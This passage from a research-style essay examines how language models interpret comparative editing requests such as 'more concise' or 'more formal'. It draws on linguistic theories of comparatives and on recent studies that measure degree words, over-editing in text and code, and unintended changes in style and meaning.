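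Google's *RewriteLM* (Shu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) mixes the readings in another way. People wrote the edited texts for its test set of 1,629 examples. If a text "already met" the instruction "make it more formal", the guidelines told them to use it as the answer and write a less formal version as the source. This treats "more formal" as a threshold that a text can already have passed. On the comparative reading, a text can't already meet the instruction, because no text is more formal than itself.

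The guidelines also call for "maximum word change", and for "make it more polite" they call for a result that is "much more polite" than the source. This is still a comparative reading, because the source remains the baseline, but it adds the word "much", which the user never typed. A slightly more polite version would satisfy the literal instruction but not the guidelines.

For training, Shu and colleagues used automatic rules to label outputs as good or bad. When keywords identified a request as one for shortening, an output longer than 60% of the source counted as bad. By that rule, any version of the tenant's 240-word email with more than 144 words would fail. The people who shortened texts for the test set cut much less, to an average of 80% of the source length. Despite the rule, average output length on the test set's shortening requests rose from 65% of the source before this stage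 of training to 94% in the final version. The scoring also rewarded keeping the content, which may have outweighed the length rule.

Newer work handles parts of the problem better, though mostly not through the wording of the request. *EdiText* (2025) presents an editing method with numerical settings for how far an edit goes, and tests it on formality and toxic language. A user could move a text part of the way towards formal by adjusting a number instead of typing "more". The paper's prompt for a comparison model asks for an edit "in a {} manner", with the style filled in, which is closer to "formal" than to "more formal". *Bridging the Editing Gap in LLMs* (2025) offers precise edits to encyclopedia text, code, database queries and LaTeX documents, so it is more relevant to over-editing than to how far "more" should go.

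*Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to treating an edit as a direction. It trains a classifier to recognise improvements in fluency, using human edits as positive examples and the same edits in reverse as negative ones. Each pair of texts therefore gets opposite labels depending on which text comes first. The labels give the direction of a change but not its size, and they concern fluency rather than formality.

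*Making Revisions Understandable*, a September 2026 survey, organises revision datasets by the size of the text unit, the labels for edit actions and intentions, and any added context. It doesn't organise them by how far a revision moves the text along a property such as formality. Most of these datasets had other aims, and methods for training on such differences in degree are a separate topic.

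### What happens to texts that are already good

If training has taught models to aim for a fixed level, they should raise texts below that level and lower texts above it. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, June 2026) seems to show this. In the study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with Gemini 3.1 Pro for comparison, edited 90 abstracts of computer science papers, made up of 45 originals and 45 AI-generated versions of them.

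The prompts include the instruction to "improve the quality of the scientific abstract", along with a description of what a good abstract contains, a recommended length of 150 to 200 words and a ban on new information. They contain no request such as "make it clearer", but "improve" means "make better", so the request is comparative in meaning. One version also includes a rubric for five properties, on which 0 is "typical" and positive scores are better than typical.

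- Agency is how clearly the sentences say who does what.
- Economy is how efficiently the text conveys information.
- Structure is how closely subjects, verbs and objects follow one another.
- Coherence is how well each sentence connects with the next.
- Framing is where the context and the main claim appear.

For each property, the researchers split the abstracts into halves at the median and compared their percentiles before and after editing. The table gives the researchers' rounded figures for the rubric prompt, along with the gap between the two halves and the midpoint, both calculated from those figures.

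| Property | Weaker half | Stronger half | Gap | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 26 → 60 | 75 → 71 | 49 → 11 | 50 → 66 |
| Economy | 24 → 42 | 74 → 79 | 50 → 36 | 49 → 61 |
| Structure | 26 → 45 | 76 → 73 | 50 → 28 | 51 → 59 |
| Coherence | 25 → 36 | 74 → 60 | 49 → 24 | 49 → 48 |
| Framing | 33 → 50 | 76 → 64 | 43 → 14 | 55 → 57 |

Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the models make bad abstracts average and good ones worse. That fits the results for coherence and framing, where the stronger half of the abstracts lost 14 and 12 percentile points. It fits the other properties less well. The stronger half improved in economy, and its small losses in agency and structure could be due to chance. The weaker half rose well above the middle in agency.

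A threshold reading, on which the model only checks that an abstract is good enough, can't explain the losses, since the model would then leave a strong abstract alone. A fixed target could explain them, but so could regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. An abstract can be in the top half for coherence partly because it is well organised and partly by luck. For example, one of the coherence measures counts words that recur from one sentence to the next, so an abstract may score well because its author happened to repeat a term. Thorough rewording is likely to remove such chance repetitions, which lowers the score even if the editor isn't aiming for a particular level.

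The two explanations predict somewhat different numbers. If a model always reached a fixed target, the gap between the two halves would shrink to zero. The gap didn't close for any property, although it came close for agency. Regression to the mean alone would narrow the gap and leave the midpoint about where it was. This happened for coherence and framing, the two properties on which the strong abstracts clearly got worse. For agency, economy and structure, the midpoint rose by between 8 and 15 points, so the models made real improvements on those properties as the rubric measures them.

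This doesn't rule out a fixed target. A model might move each abstract only part of the way towards one, and if each property had its own target, this could fit every row of the table. The target would be at about the 70th percentile for agency and about the 46th for coherence. But it is odd for a model to aim below the middle on coherence when higher is better in the rubric it was given.

The study also covers 869 editing sessions by people, who had a financial incentive to produce abstracts that reviewers would accept and no reason to aim for a typical one. Yet their edits improved the weakest quarter of passages in nearly every respect and, on average, worsened the strongest quarter for all five properties and every type of edit. When people replaced wording, for example, coherence rose by 0.48 on the study's standardised scale in the weakest passages and fell by 0.33 in the strongest.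 A few of the other losses were too small to distinguish from chance. These figures are for passages rather than whole abstracts, so they can't be compared directly with the models' results, but they show that the pattern can arise without anyone misreading a comparative.

The amount of rewriting may also matter. In another experiment, the models edited only passages that a person had edited. Under the rubric prompt, 89% of the models' edits affected a sentence or more, compared with 37% of the human edits. When the researchers told the models to match the size of the human edit, the models' share fell to 53%. Abstracts that started out strong then lost 2.8 percentile points of coherence instead of 5.3, though that difference could be due to chance. Abstracts that started out weak gained less on most properties. Smaller edits should cause smaller losses whether the losses come from regression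 to the mean or from the models moving the text towards a target.

A better test would be to have the models reword strong abstracts with no instruction to improve them. If coherence fell just as far, the loss would come from rewording and not from how the models interpreted "improve".

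## How large a change the request calls for

A model can revise the right draft in the requested direction and still change too little to be useful. Suppose the tenant types "make it more concise" and the model deletes only the word "very", leaving 239 words. The result is shorter, so it meets the literal request, but she would probably assume that something had gone wrong.

### A difference worth asking for

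English can also compare things with "long compared to", which requires a bigger difference than "longer" does. In *Modes of Comparison*, Kennedy imagines a 600-word essay next to a 200-word one. The first is both "longer than" the second and "long compared to" it. Next to a 597-word essay, it is still longer, but "long compared to that essay" sounds wrong. Kennedy explains that the plain adjective "long" applies only to things that stand out in length. If a 600-word essay stands out, so does a 597-word one, so "long" can't separate them. "Longer" doesn't require either essay to stand out, so a three-word difference is enough.

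Van Rooij, in *Implicit versus explicit comparatives*, captures the contrast by adding a margin, ε, to the formula for the comparative. If h is height, then

"John is tall compared to Mary" means h(John) > h(Mary) + ε

In his analysis, this sentence means "John is significantly taller than Mary". It therefore implies that John is taller than Mary, but John can be taller than Mary without the sentence being true.

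Differences within the margin can add up to one that exceeds it. Suppose ε is 20 words and the tenant has versions of her email with 240, 225 and 210 words. No version is significantly shorter than the one before it, but the 210-word version is significantly shorter than the 240-word one. Van Rooij uses this pattern to derive the ordinary comparative, "shorter", from the stricter "significantly shorter". The 210-word version is significantly shorter than the 240-word version but not than the 225-word one, so the 225-word version must be shorter than the 240-word one.

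Castillo-Gamboa, Wellwood and Rudin (2021) tested the contrast in *Being tall compared to compared to being tall and being taller*. Forty participants saw sets of 12 lines, with one blue and another red. Some judged whether the blue line was "taller than" the red one, and others whether it was "tall compared to" it. The researchers counted how often people accepted the sentence when the blue line was longer and rejected it when the red line was. For "taller than", the rate was 91% whether the two colored lines were one, three or five places apart in the set. For "tall compared to", it rose from 90% to 92% and then 94% as the lines got further apart.

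This supports the idea of a margin. But even with neighbouring lines, people treated the two sentences almost alike, so the experiment provides little evidence of how large the margin is.

In Castillo-Gamboa and colleagues' own analysis, one person is tall compared to another only if the difference in their heights reaches a threshold, which is separate from the threshold for "tall". If the threshold for "tall" is 170 cm and the threshold for the difference is 5 cm, then Alice at 160 cm is tall compared to Bob at 150 cm, though she isn't tall. Carol at 180 cm is tall, but not tall compared to Dan at 179 cm. The threshold for the difference also depends on context. A golden retriever that is 2 cm taller than another may count as tall compared to it at a golden retriever show, but may not among dogs of all breeds.

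"More concise" is an ordinary comparative, so the tenant's words include no such threshold. It comes instead from the fact that she bothered to ask. Typing a request and reading the result takes effort, as it does for the speakers in Tessler and Goodman's model, and hardly anyone would make that effort to lose one word. With m again equal to minus the word count, a sensible reading therefore adds a condition:

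m(new) − m(baseline) ≥ d

Here d is the smallest difference worth asking for. If the original is 240 words and d is 25, a rewrite of 239 words fails and one of 215 passes. Like the threshold for the dogs, d varies with the situation. Cutting ten words matters much more in a headline than in an email. If the letting agency's web form rejects 240 words but accepts 239, d is one word.

The condition still sets no upper limit, but users can specify the amount, because a comparative can include a measurement. Kennedy points out that "Kim is 10 cm taller than Lee" gives the size of the difference, whereas "compared to Lee, Kim is 10 cm tall" is odd. The tenant could ask for an email "40 words shorter". A degree word sets the size less precisely. Some image editors use a slider instead, as in *UniSlider* (2026).

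### What a degree word adds

One way to interpret degree words is to give each a fixed range. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* measures properties such as length and formality on scales from 0 to 1, which span the middle 95% of values in a collection of 8,303 texts. Its prompts use "slightly" for changes smaller than 0.2, "much" for changes larger than 0.5, and no degree word for those in between.

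The length scale ran from 78 to 1,509 words, so a change of 0.2 is about 286 words, which is more than the tenant's whole email. By this definition, nobody could make her email "shorter", only "slightly shorter". The scoring also groups all reductions of less than 0.2 together, so the 239-word reply would count as the right amount for "slightly shorter". Fixed ranges make results comparable across many texts, but they don't adjust for the smallest worthwhile difference, which depends on the text.

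The researchers measured error as the gap between the requested and actual change, divided by the requested change. A perfect result scores 0, and an unchanged text scores 1. The median error was 0.667 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Even the larger model typically missed by almost half of the requested change, though the measure doesn't distinguish too much change from too little. Some error was inevitable because the prompts didn't specify what amounts "slightly" and "much" stood for. In a simpler test, the smaller model returned the text unchanged in 13.2% of cases. These models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones.

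Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, avoided the difficulty of measuring text by asking for numbers. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 set the percentage of time that workers in an imaginary organisation spent on each of three tasks, and the percentages had to add up to 100. Tabach tested ten degree words, repeating each prompt 30 times at each of two temperatures, which control how random a model's answers are. The study had 6,620 runs in total, including runs of a few control prompts that asked for exact figures, which the model reproduced correctly.

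In 600 of those runs, the prompt gave no current level, only a statement such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation." The table shows the median share the model gave to innovation at the lower temperature.

| Degree word | Share of time for innovation |
|---|---|
| slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 50% |
| moderately | 45% |
| considerably, substantially, significantly | 60% to 70% |
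| drastically, dramatically | 70% |

The model distinguished weak words from strong ones but not the four weakest from each other. "Moderately" produced a smaller change than "slightly", and Tabach suggests the model may have interpreted it as advice to keep things moderate.

The 50% figure is a level, whereas "slightly more" describes a change. If the architects were spending 45% of their time on innovation, 50% would be a slight increase. From 10% it would be a fivefold increase, and from 60% it would be a cut. With no baseline, the model used something like the fixed targets described in the previous section. Tabach also didn't test plain "more time", so the model may produce 50% for any request for a modest increase, or for an increase with no degree word.

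### When the prompt states the starting level

Another 6,000 runs used prompts that gave the baseline, a current share ranging from 0% to 89%, followed by an instruction to "slightly increase innovation" or the same instruction with one of the other nine degree words in place of "slightly".

The starting share explained far more of the variation in the results than the degree word did. Grouping the runs by starting share gave 0.782 on a scale from 0 to 1, while grouping them by degree word gave 0.079. These figures come from separate tests, so they are not parts of one total.

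Much of this contrast is simple arithmetic, because the test measured the final share, which is the starting share plus a change. If a model always added 2 points for "slightly", 20 for "drastically", and amounts in between for the other words, it would follow the degree words perfectly, but its final shares would still depend mostly on whether it started at 0% or 75%.

The gap between weak and strong words is better evidence. When the starting share was 0% or 5%, strong words raised it by about 40 points more than weak ones. The gap was 5 points from a start of 50%, and there was no gap from 75% because all ten words led to a share of 80%. For starting shares up to 25%, the choice of word explained 65.3% of the variation and the starting share explained 12.5%. For starting shares between 32% and 75%, the word explained 6.5% and the starting share explained 88.0%.

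Stating the baseline seems to help a model match the size of a change to the degree word, at least when the starting share is low enough to leave plenty of room for an increase. When the starting share was 10% or less, the correlation between the strength of the word and the final share was above 0.91, compared with 0.845 when the prompt gave no baseline. But the two sets of prompts also differed in wording. "Spend slightly more time" became "slightly increase", and Kennedy and Levin argue that a verb of change already includes a starting point, so some of the improvement could be due to the verb.

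The experiment can't show whether other models behave this way, or whether "slightly decrease" works like "slightly increase". Apart from the controls, its 6,620 runs repeat just 110 different prompts, so they are less evidence than they sound. Tabach also ranked the ten words himself instead of having people rate them, and the reference grammar he used for help lists only three. If people also use "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" interchangeably, the model was right to give them all the same number.

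### Smaller steps near a limit

Claude Haiku 4.5 made smaller changes as the starting share rose. Whether that was a mistake depends on how you measure an increase. A model could add a fixed number of points, a proportion of the current share, or a proportion of the gap between the current share and 100%. With steps of 10 points or one-fifth, all three rules turn 50% into 60%, but they give different results from other starting points. The last column of the table shows shares that Tabach reports or that follow from the increases he gives.

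| Starting share | 10 points more | One-fifth more than now | One-fifth of the remaining room | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 28% | 21.6% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| 32% | 42% | 38.4% | 45.6% | 45.6% |
| 53% | 63% | 63.6% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| 75% | 85% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 89% | 99% | impossible | 91.2% | 91.2% |

The model's results match the rule in the fourth column exactly. Tabach suggests that the uneven decimals reflect the uneven starting numbers, but a simpler explanation is that the model often took one-fifth of the time still assigned to the other two tasks. Tabach also gives examples in which it didn't, such as going from 10% to 15% and from 25% to 30%. The 75% row holds for all ten words and the 89% row only for "drastically". Tabach doesn't name the words behind the first three rows.

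Taking a proportion of the remaining time makes sense in this task, because any extra time for innovation has to come from the other two tasks. Adding 10 points to 89% would leave those tasks only 1% between them. But using the same proportion for every word looks like an error, because the user's choice of word made no difference. From 75%, the model could have taken a tenth of the remaining time for "slightly" and three-fifths for "drastically", reaching 77.5% and 90%.

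When the starting share was 89%, the model left the shares unchanged in 121 of 300 runs at the lower temperature, usually explaining that they had to add up to 100%. The five weaker words, including "slightly", always produced a small increase. "Considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" never produced an increase, while "dramatically" produced one in 1 of 30 runs and "drastically" in 28 of 30.

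Making no change can be reasonable here. With 11 points left, perhaps no possible increase would count as considerable, and explaining that is more useful than making a token change. But the same reasoning should apply to "drastically". Tabach suggests that the model took that word to mean "as much as possible", though a rise of 2.2 points doesn't fit that reading well unless something else limited the increase.

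Texts have limits of this sort too. Suppose the tenant's email can't go below 90 words without losing the dates, the deadline or the times for a visit. At 240 words it has 150 to spare, and cutting a fifth of those would leave 210. If it had only 100 words, the same rule would remove two, and the tenant would again have a reply that isn't worth reading. Near a limit, the largest sensible step can be smaller than the smallest step worth asking for. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* excludes requests for more of a property that a text already has in the extreme, on the grounds that they are not meaningful, but a user who can't see how little is left to cut may still make such a request.

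### Knowing the direction but not the amount

A model may have trouble with amounts because it has learned which things have more of a property but not how much they have. Attia and Chudziak (2026) tested for this in *Knowing Which, Not How Much* by asking seven models how much emphasis eight political parties in Japan and South Korea put on issues such as the environment and military spending. The correct answers came from the Manifesto Project, whose trained coders work out what percentage of each party's election manifesto concerns each issue.

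In some prompts, a model had to say which of a country's four parties emphasised an issue most. In others, it had to rate how much of a single party's manifesto was about the issue, on a four-level scale from less than 1% to more than 10%. The table compares the models with the best fixed answer, such as naming the same party every time.

| Task | Models | Best fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% |
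| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Place one party at the correct level | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Place one party within one level | 58.8% | 80.7% |

The models ranked the parties much better than a fixed answer did, but placed them less accurately than one. Their placements were generally too high. They rated an issue a moderate or core priority 72.2% of the time, when the true figure was 33.7%. If a model overrates every party by a similar amount, its ranking can still be right. Attia and Chudziak derived rankings from the models' placements, and these identified the correct party in 52.8% of cases. That is close to the 60.0% the models achieved on the same cases when asked directly, though there were only 36 rankings to check.

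Placement rose to 95.6% when the prompt supplied the correct levels, but because those levels were the answer, this shows only that the models could use the scale. Attia and Chudziak think the models lacked the levels because people often write that one party cares more about welfare than another but rarely give a percentage.

The same may be true of formality. People say that one letter is more formal than another, but they almost never rate a letter's formality on a scale. A model could therefore be good at making a text more formal but poor at judging whether it is formal enough. This is a conjecture, because Attia and Chudziak tested what models remember about parties, whereas a model editing an email has the text in front of it.

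Results also differ for quantities that people do write down. Attia and Chudziak cite work by Lehmann and colleagues on facts such as river lengths and city populations, where ranking items by the figures a model gave for each was more accurate than having the model compare them directly. A word count is more like the length of a river than the emphasis in a manifesto, so a model should judge "shorter" more reliably than "more formal", especially if it can use a program to count the words.

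### How far models go on "shorter" and "simpler"

Few published studies test a plain "make it shorter" request and also record what the user wanted, but related tasks suggest a range. The people who shortened texts for the *RewriteLM* test set cut a fifth of the length on average. In *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite arguments, the models' average reductions ranged from 4.66% to 37.39%. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a Claude Haiku model was asked to rewrite solutions to competition mathematics problems "as succinctly as possible", and a typical solution went from about 2,100 characters to 590.

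In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), models shortened a "skill", a set of written instructions for an AI agent. The original had 4,550 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the rewrites had 2,525 to 2,981.

The last column of the table applies the same proportions to the tenant's email.

| Task | Length removed | A 240-word email would become |
|---|---|---|
| People shortening texts | 20% | 192 words |
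| Models rewriting arguments | 5% to 37% | 229 to 150 words |
| Models shortening agent instructions | 34% to 45% | 157 to 133 words |
| A model rewriting solutions "as succinctly as possible" | 72% | 67 words |

The range of these figures shows that a proportion from one task is a poor guide to the right amount for another. It doesn't show that models cut more than people do, because the texts and instructions differ. The mathematics solutions, for example, contained a lot of predictable filler, such as "Let us consider".

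A request for a "simpler" text also leaves open whether to simplify the vocabulary, simplify the sentences or reduce the length. *Taming CATS* (2026) reports that models can learn to reach a requested reading level reasonably well but have more difficulty with a requested length. The complex and simple versions in the training data tend to be about equally long, so the data contains few examples of large cuts.

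Large cuts can also do harm. Agents completed fewer tasks when they used skills that models had shortened, while a computer program's milder cut, to 3,566 tokens, made no clear difference. The size of the cut may not fully explain this, since the program and the models probably removed different things. The shorter instructions didn't save work either, as the agent processed an average of 50,726 tokens per task with one of the models' rewrites, compared with 47,529 with the original.

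Human readers may also find a shortened text harder to read. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026), the more a model shortened a text, the more the predicted reading time per word tended to rise, as the words became longer, rarer and more varied. A shorter text can still be quicker to read overall. If a model halved the tenant's email to 120 words, the landlord would take longer to read it only if he spent more than twice as long on each word.

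## What should stay the same

The tenant who typed "make it more concise" mentioned only one property of her email. Anyone editing it would still keep the Friday deadline and the "Hi Tom" greeting, because a request to change one thing normally implies that the rest should stay the same.

One reason is the word "it". A model could write a new 150-word email about a broken boiler, but that would replace her email instead of shortening it. Kennedy and Levin's measure of change relies on a similar assumption, since it compares the same thing at the start and end of an event.

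Her silence about the facts, greeting and tone is another reason to preserve them. She chose them herself and could have asked for changes in a few more words, so a reader can infer that she is content with them, or at least isn't asking for help with them. The inference can be wrong, since she may have mistyped the date of a breakdown without noticing. She can also cancel it by writing "Make it more concise and fix anything else that looks wrong". That request isn't contradictory, so the instruction to preserve the rest is implied by the original request and isn't part of the meaning of "more concise".

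### Why other things change too

No model can fully follow the implied instruction to keep everything else the same. Cutting an email from 240 words to 180, for example, will probably remove some warmth, emphasis or detail.

A model asked to change one property of a text may also change another. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* measures reading difficulty from the length of words and sentences, and formality from the mix of nouns, pronouns and other parts of speech, so a writer can in principle raise one without the other. But when prompts asked Llama 3.3 for a text that was harder to read and didn't mention formality, the result tended to be more formal too. The model also missed its targets by more when asked to move the two in opposite directions, as in "harder to read and less formal" (a median error of 0.535), than when asked to move them in the same direction (0.404).

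For a request about a single property, the study's score for side effects is

side effects = change in the other properties / total change

Suppose a user wants formality to rise by 0.3 and nothing else to change, and the model raises formality and reading difficulty by 0.2 each. The total change is the straight-line distance, √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28. The score is the unrequested change divided by the total change, 0.2 / 0.28 = 0.71. Llama 3.3 had a median score of 0.718, although those prompts asked for changes to three properties at once. A model that returns the text untouched gets a perfect 0, so the score is useful only alongside a measure of whether the model did what the user asked.

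### A rule for separating necessary from needless changes

Undoing one change at a time tests whether each was necessary. A change was necessary if the text falls short of the request or stops making sense without it, and needless if the text meets the request just as well. Replacing "Hi Tom" with "Dear Tom" may be necessary when the request is "more formal" but is needless when it is "more concise".

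Shortening needs an extra step, because undoing any cut makes the text longer and the test alone would therefore excuse every cut. The model also has to compare the cuts with each other and choose the version that loses least among those that are short enough:

minimise loss(new), subject to m(new) − m(baseline) ≥ t

Here t is the size of change the user probably wants, and "loss" is the total value to the user of everything the rewrite drops or alters. A model can only estimate that value, but it is often obvious which parts matter more. For example, the deadline matters more than the thanks for the window, which matters more than a stock opening phrase.

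The table applies the rule to some possible edits, supposing the tenant wants about 180 words.

| Edit to the tenant's email | Words saved | Judgement for "more concise" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "I am writing to let you know that" | 8 | Make it, because it costs nothing |
| Merge two sentences about the plumber | 9 | Make it, if both facts survive |
| Correct a verb in the merged sentence | 0 | Necessary, or the sentence is ungrammatical |
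| Delete the two times for a visit | 14 | Avoid it while cheaper cuts remain |
| Replace "Hi Tom" with "Dear Sir" | 0 | Needless |
| Replace "broke down" with "experienced a failure" | −1 | Needless, and longer |

Researchers who study grammar correction make a similar distinction. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) separates minimal corrections from freer editing, and cites evidence that models asked to correct grammar routinely mix necessary fixes with subjective changes meant to improve fluency. Those changes would be unnecessary if the request were "correct the grammar" but might be necessary if it were "make it flow better".

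### Measuring needless changes in code

Needless changes are easier to measure in bug fixing, which Zhu and colleagues chose because they could know the smallest correct edit in advance. A request to fix a bug resembles a comparative request, since the user supplies existing work, asks for one improvement and expects the rest to stay the same. Unlike a request to make text "more concise", though, a bug fix has a clear end point, so their results are evidence about over-editing but not about how large a change a comparative request calls for.

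They took 400 short Python problems with known solutions from a public collection called BigCodeBench and planted one or two small bugs in each solution, such as changing "<" to "<=". They kept a program only if the bugs made it fail its tests. Reversing the bugs gives the known repair, which changes at most two lines, and in half of the programs changes only a single token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark).

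The main measure is the excess edit distance:

E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

- C is the program with the bug, G is the known repair and M is the model's repair.
- d is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one program into the other, divided by the token count of the longer program.

An E of 0 means that the model's edit was as small as the known repair. Take a made-up function that should count the prices below a limit, with this faulty line as its whole body:

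`return sum(1 for p in prices if p <= limit)`

The line has 13 tokens, and the known repair changes "<=" to "<", so d(G, C) = 1/13 = 0.08. Suppose a model makes that repair but also adds `if not prices: return 0` above the line. This adds six tokens, for a total of seven edits in a program of 19 tokens, so d(M, C) = 7/19 = 0.37 and E is about 0.29. The added line is unnecessary because the original line already gives 0 for an empty list.

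The researchers also checked whether the measure matches human judgement. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models had written them. Where the developers reached a majority view, they found the repair with the lower excess easier to review in 94.8% of cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%.

A large edit isn't always needless, however. In a separate check of 100 working repairs with a high excess, one reviewer found unnecessary changes in 79 and valid alternative fixes in 17, and couldn't decide on the other four. The formula counts a different but equally local fix as over-editing, and it would make this mistake more often with prose, where a sentence can have many good versions.

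### The effect of asking a model to preserve the code

Zhu and colleagues gave the models each program with two versions of the request. The plain version ended "Fix and complete my function", and the other added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The table shows some of the models that reasoned before answering. The excess is an average over working repairs only.

| Model | Fixed, plain request | Excess, plain request | Fixed, with added clause | Excess, with added clause |
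|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 0.06 | 92.0% | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.07 | 93.0% | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.10 | 87.8% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.14 | 87.7% | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.30 | 83.3% | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.27 | 77.0% | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.39 | 81.0% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.44 | 78.5% | 0.23 |

With the plain request, the models in these rows that changed the least also tended to fix the most programs, so reliable repairs did not require large edits. How hard a bug was to fix doesn't explain the large edits either. Among the bug types that led to the most over-editing, models were best at fixing wrong boundaries in a slice (a selected part of a list), but those repairs had the largest excess, at 0.353.

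The added clause reduced the excess in all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and the average fell from 0.195 to 0.131. The share of programs fixed rose by 2.3 percentage points, with gains in 40 of the 50 combinations. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the clause leads a model to treat the existing code as something to preserve rather than improve.

About two-thirds of the excess remained. Part of it may come from the word "complete", which appears in both requests and could lead the model to make additions. In another test, on the smaller open model Qwen3-14B, the excess fell as the wording got stricter. It was 0.123 with the plain request, 0.074 with the added clause, 0.035 with a request for the smallest possible patch, and 0.024 with a limit of three changed lines. The model fixed about 80% of the programs with each wording. Training can also teach a model to make smaller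 edits, which a later section covers.

Some of the extra changes would matter to users even though the tests didn't detect them. GPT-5.5 sorted 530 working repairs with a very high excess by type. Of these, 64.2% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 34.7% changed what the program produced or affected. After one repair of the second kind, a program wrote its measurements as a single list when it should have written them as separate lines. It still passed its tests, but another program that reads the file line by line could fail.

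### Asking a model to preserve an author's voice

Researchers can also compare prose-editing requests with and without an instruction to preserve something. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stories averaged 244 words, about the length of the tenant's email. One prompt asked the models to improve each story while preserving its meaning, and another asked them to improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone".

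He measured 13 features of style, such as word length and the share of first-person pronouns. With the first prompt, all three models shifted all 13 features towards more polished and less personal prose. GPT-5.4, for example, changed the opening of one story from "We'd been friends since year 9" to "We had been friends since Year 9". Asking for the author's voice reduced the average size of the changes by 32%. This helped more with preventing embellishment than with keeping what the models tend to remove, and it had little effect on the loss of first-person pronouns.

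"Improve" is a broad request, so calling all these changes needless would be unfair. The remaining changes under the second prompt are better evidence of over-editing, because that prompt included an instruction to keep the author's voice. The capital letter in "Year 9" is arguably a correction, but "We had" seems to reflect only a preference for formal prose.

A general instruction not to change anything else can also make a model too cautious. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, the smaller Llama 3.1 model brought the requested properties of its rewrites closer to their targets when the prompt left out "don't change anything else". Side effects remained severe with every wording the researchers tried. Newer models may handle the instruction better.

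### When editing changes the meaning

A change of style can be irritating, but a change of meaning can make the author appear to hold a view they don't. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied both in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They first asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a language model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o-mini as they liked. Twenty-eight of the 55 produced less than 40% of their text with it or didn't use it to write at all, and the rest used it heavily.

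The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the people without a model did. Their essays were also 68.9% more likely, in relative terms, to be neutral on the question. But participants chose how much to use the model, and those with weak opinions or little interest in the task may have relied on it more, which could explain some of the neutrality. Many heavy users also had the model write much of the essay, so this part of the study concerns delegation more than editing.

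A second experiment comes closer to the tenant's situation. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised after receiving comments from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. When given a general request to revise, the models replaced far more of the vocabulary than the students had, and cut pronouns by 40% to 60%.

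The researchers also report large shifts in meaning from "minimal" edits, but the prompt for these was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." A model that rewrites the essay is following that prompt, so the result provides little evidence about how models respond to a request for small changes.

The request to revise an essay "for grammar" is a fairer test, and its effects were much smaller. Abdulhai and colleagues estimated the shift in meaning by converting each text into a list of numbers and measuring the distance between the lists. Without the expert's comments, GPT-5-mini's grammar edits shifted the essays by 0.051 on average, compared with 0.240 for its "minimal" rewrites. On a second version of the measure, its grammar edits shifted them by 0.013 without the comments and 0.042 with them. The comments often concerned content, so a model that received them with the grammar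 request may have been trying to follow conflicting instructions.

An edit can seriously change a text even when the average shift is small. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's claim and no longer supports the conclusion. The edit also dropped "perhaps", and no grammatical error required either change. Abdulhai and colleagues describe changed conclusions as frequent, but they illustrate them with selected examples instead of counting them, so the rate for grammar edits remains unclear.

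### When one quality brings another

Some unwanted changes come from how a model interprets the requested quality. In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) looked for pairs of words that a model treats as similar but people don't. They tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, two small models that are now old.

To find what a word means to a model, they measured how it changes the model's output. Suppose x is a plain prompt and o is what the model writes when the prompt also includes the word w, for example "humorous". The model represents x internally as a list of numbers, e(x). Jones and colleagues calculated

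v(w) = the gradient of log P(o | x) with respect to e(x)

P(o | x) is the probability that the model would write o after the plain prompt. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to e(x) would raise that probability fastest, so it approximates the effect of adding the word. The researchers averaged the gradient over 100 prompts. If the averaged gradients for two words pointed in almost the same direction, the model was treating the words as similar.

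Three people judged each pair of words. For example, they judged whether someone who asked for more humorous text should expect it to become more offensive. A pair counted as a possible side effect if the model treated the words as similar and all three people called the change unexpected.

The researchers then tested the pairs on real edits. Each model answered 100 ethical questions and made two edits of each answer, one to be as humorous as possible and one without targeting any particular quality. GPT-4 judged the humorous edit more offensive in all 100 cases for Mistral and in 99 for Llama.

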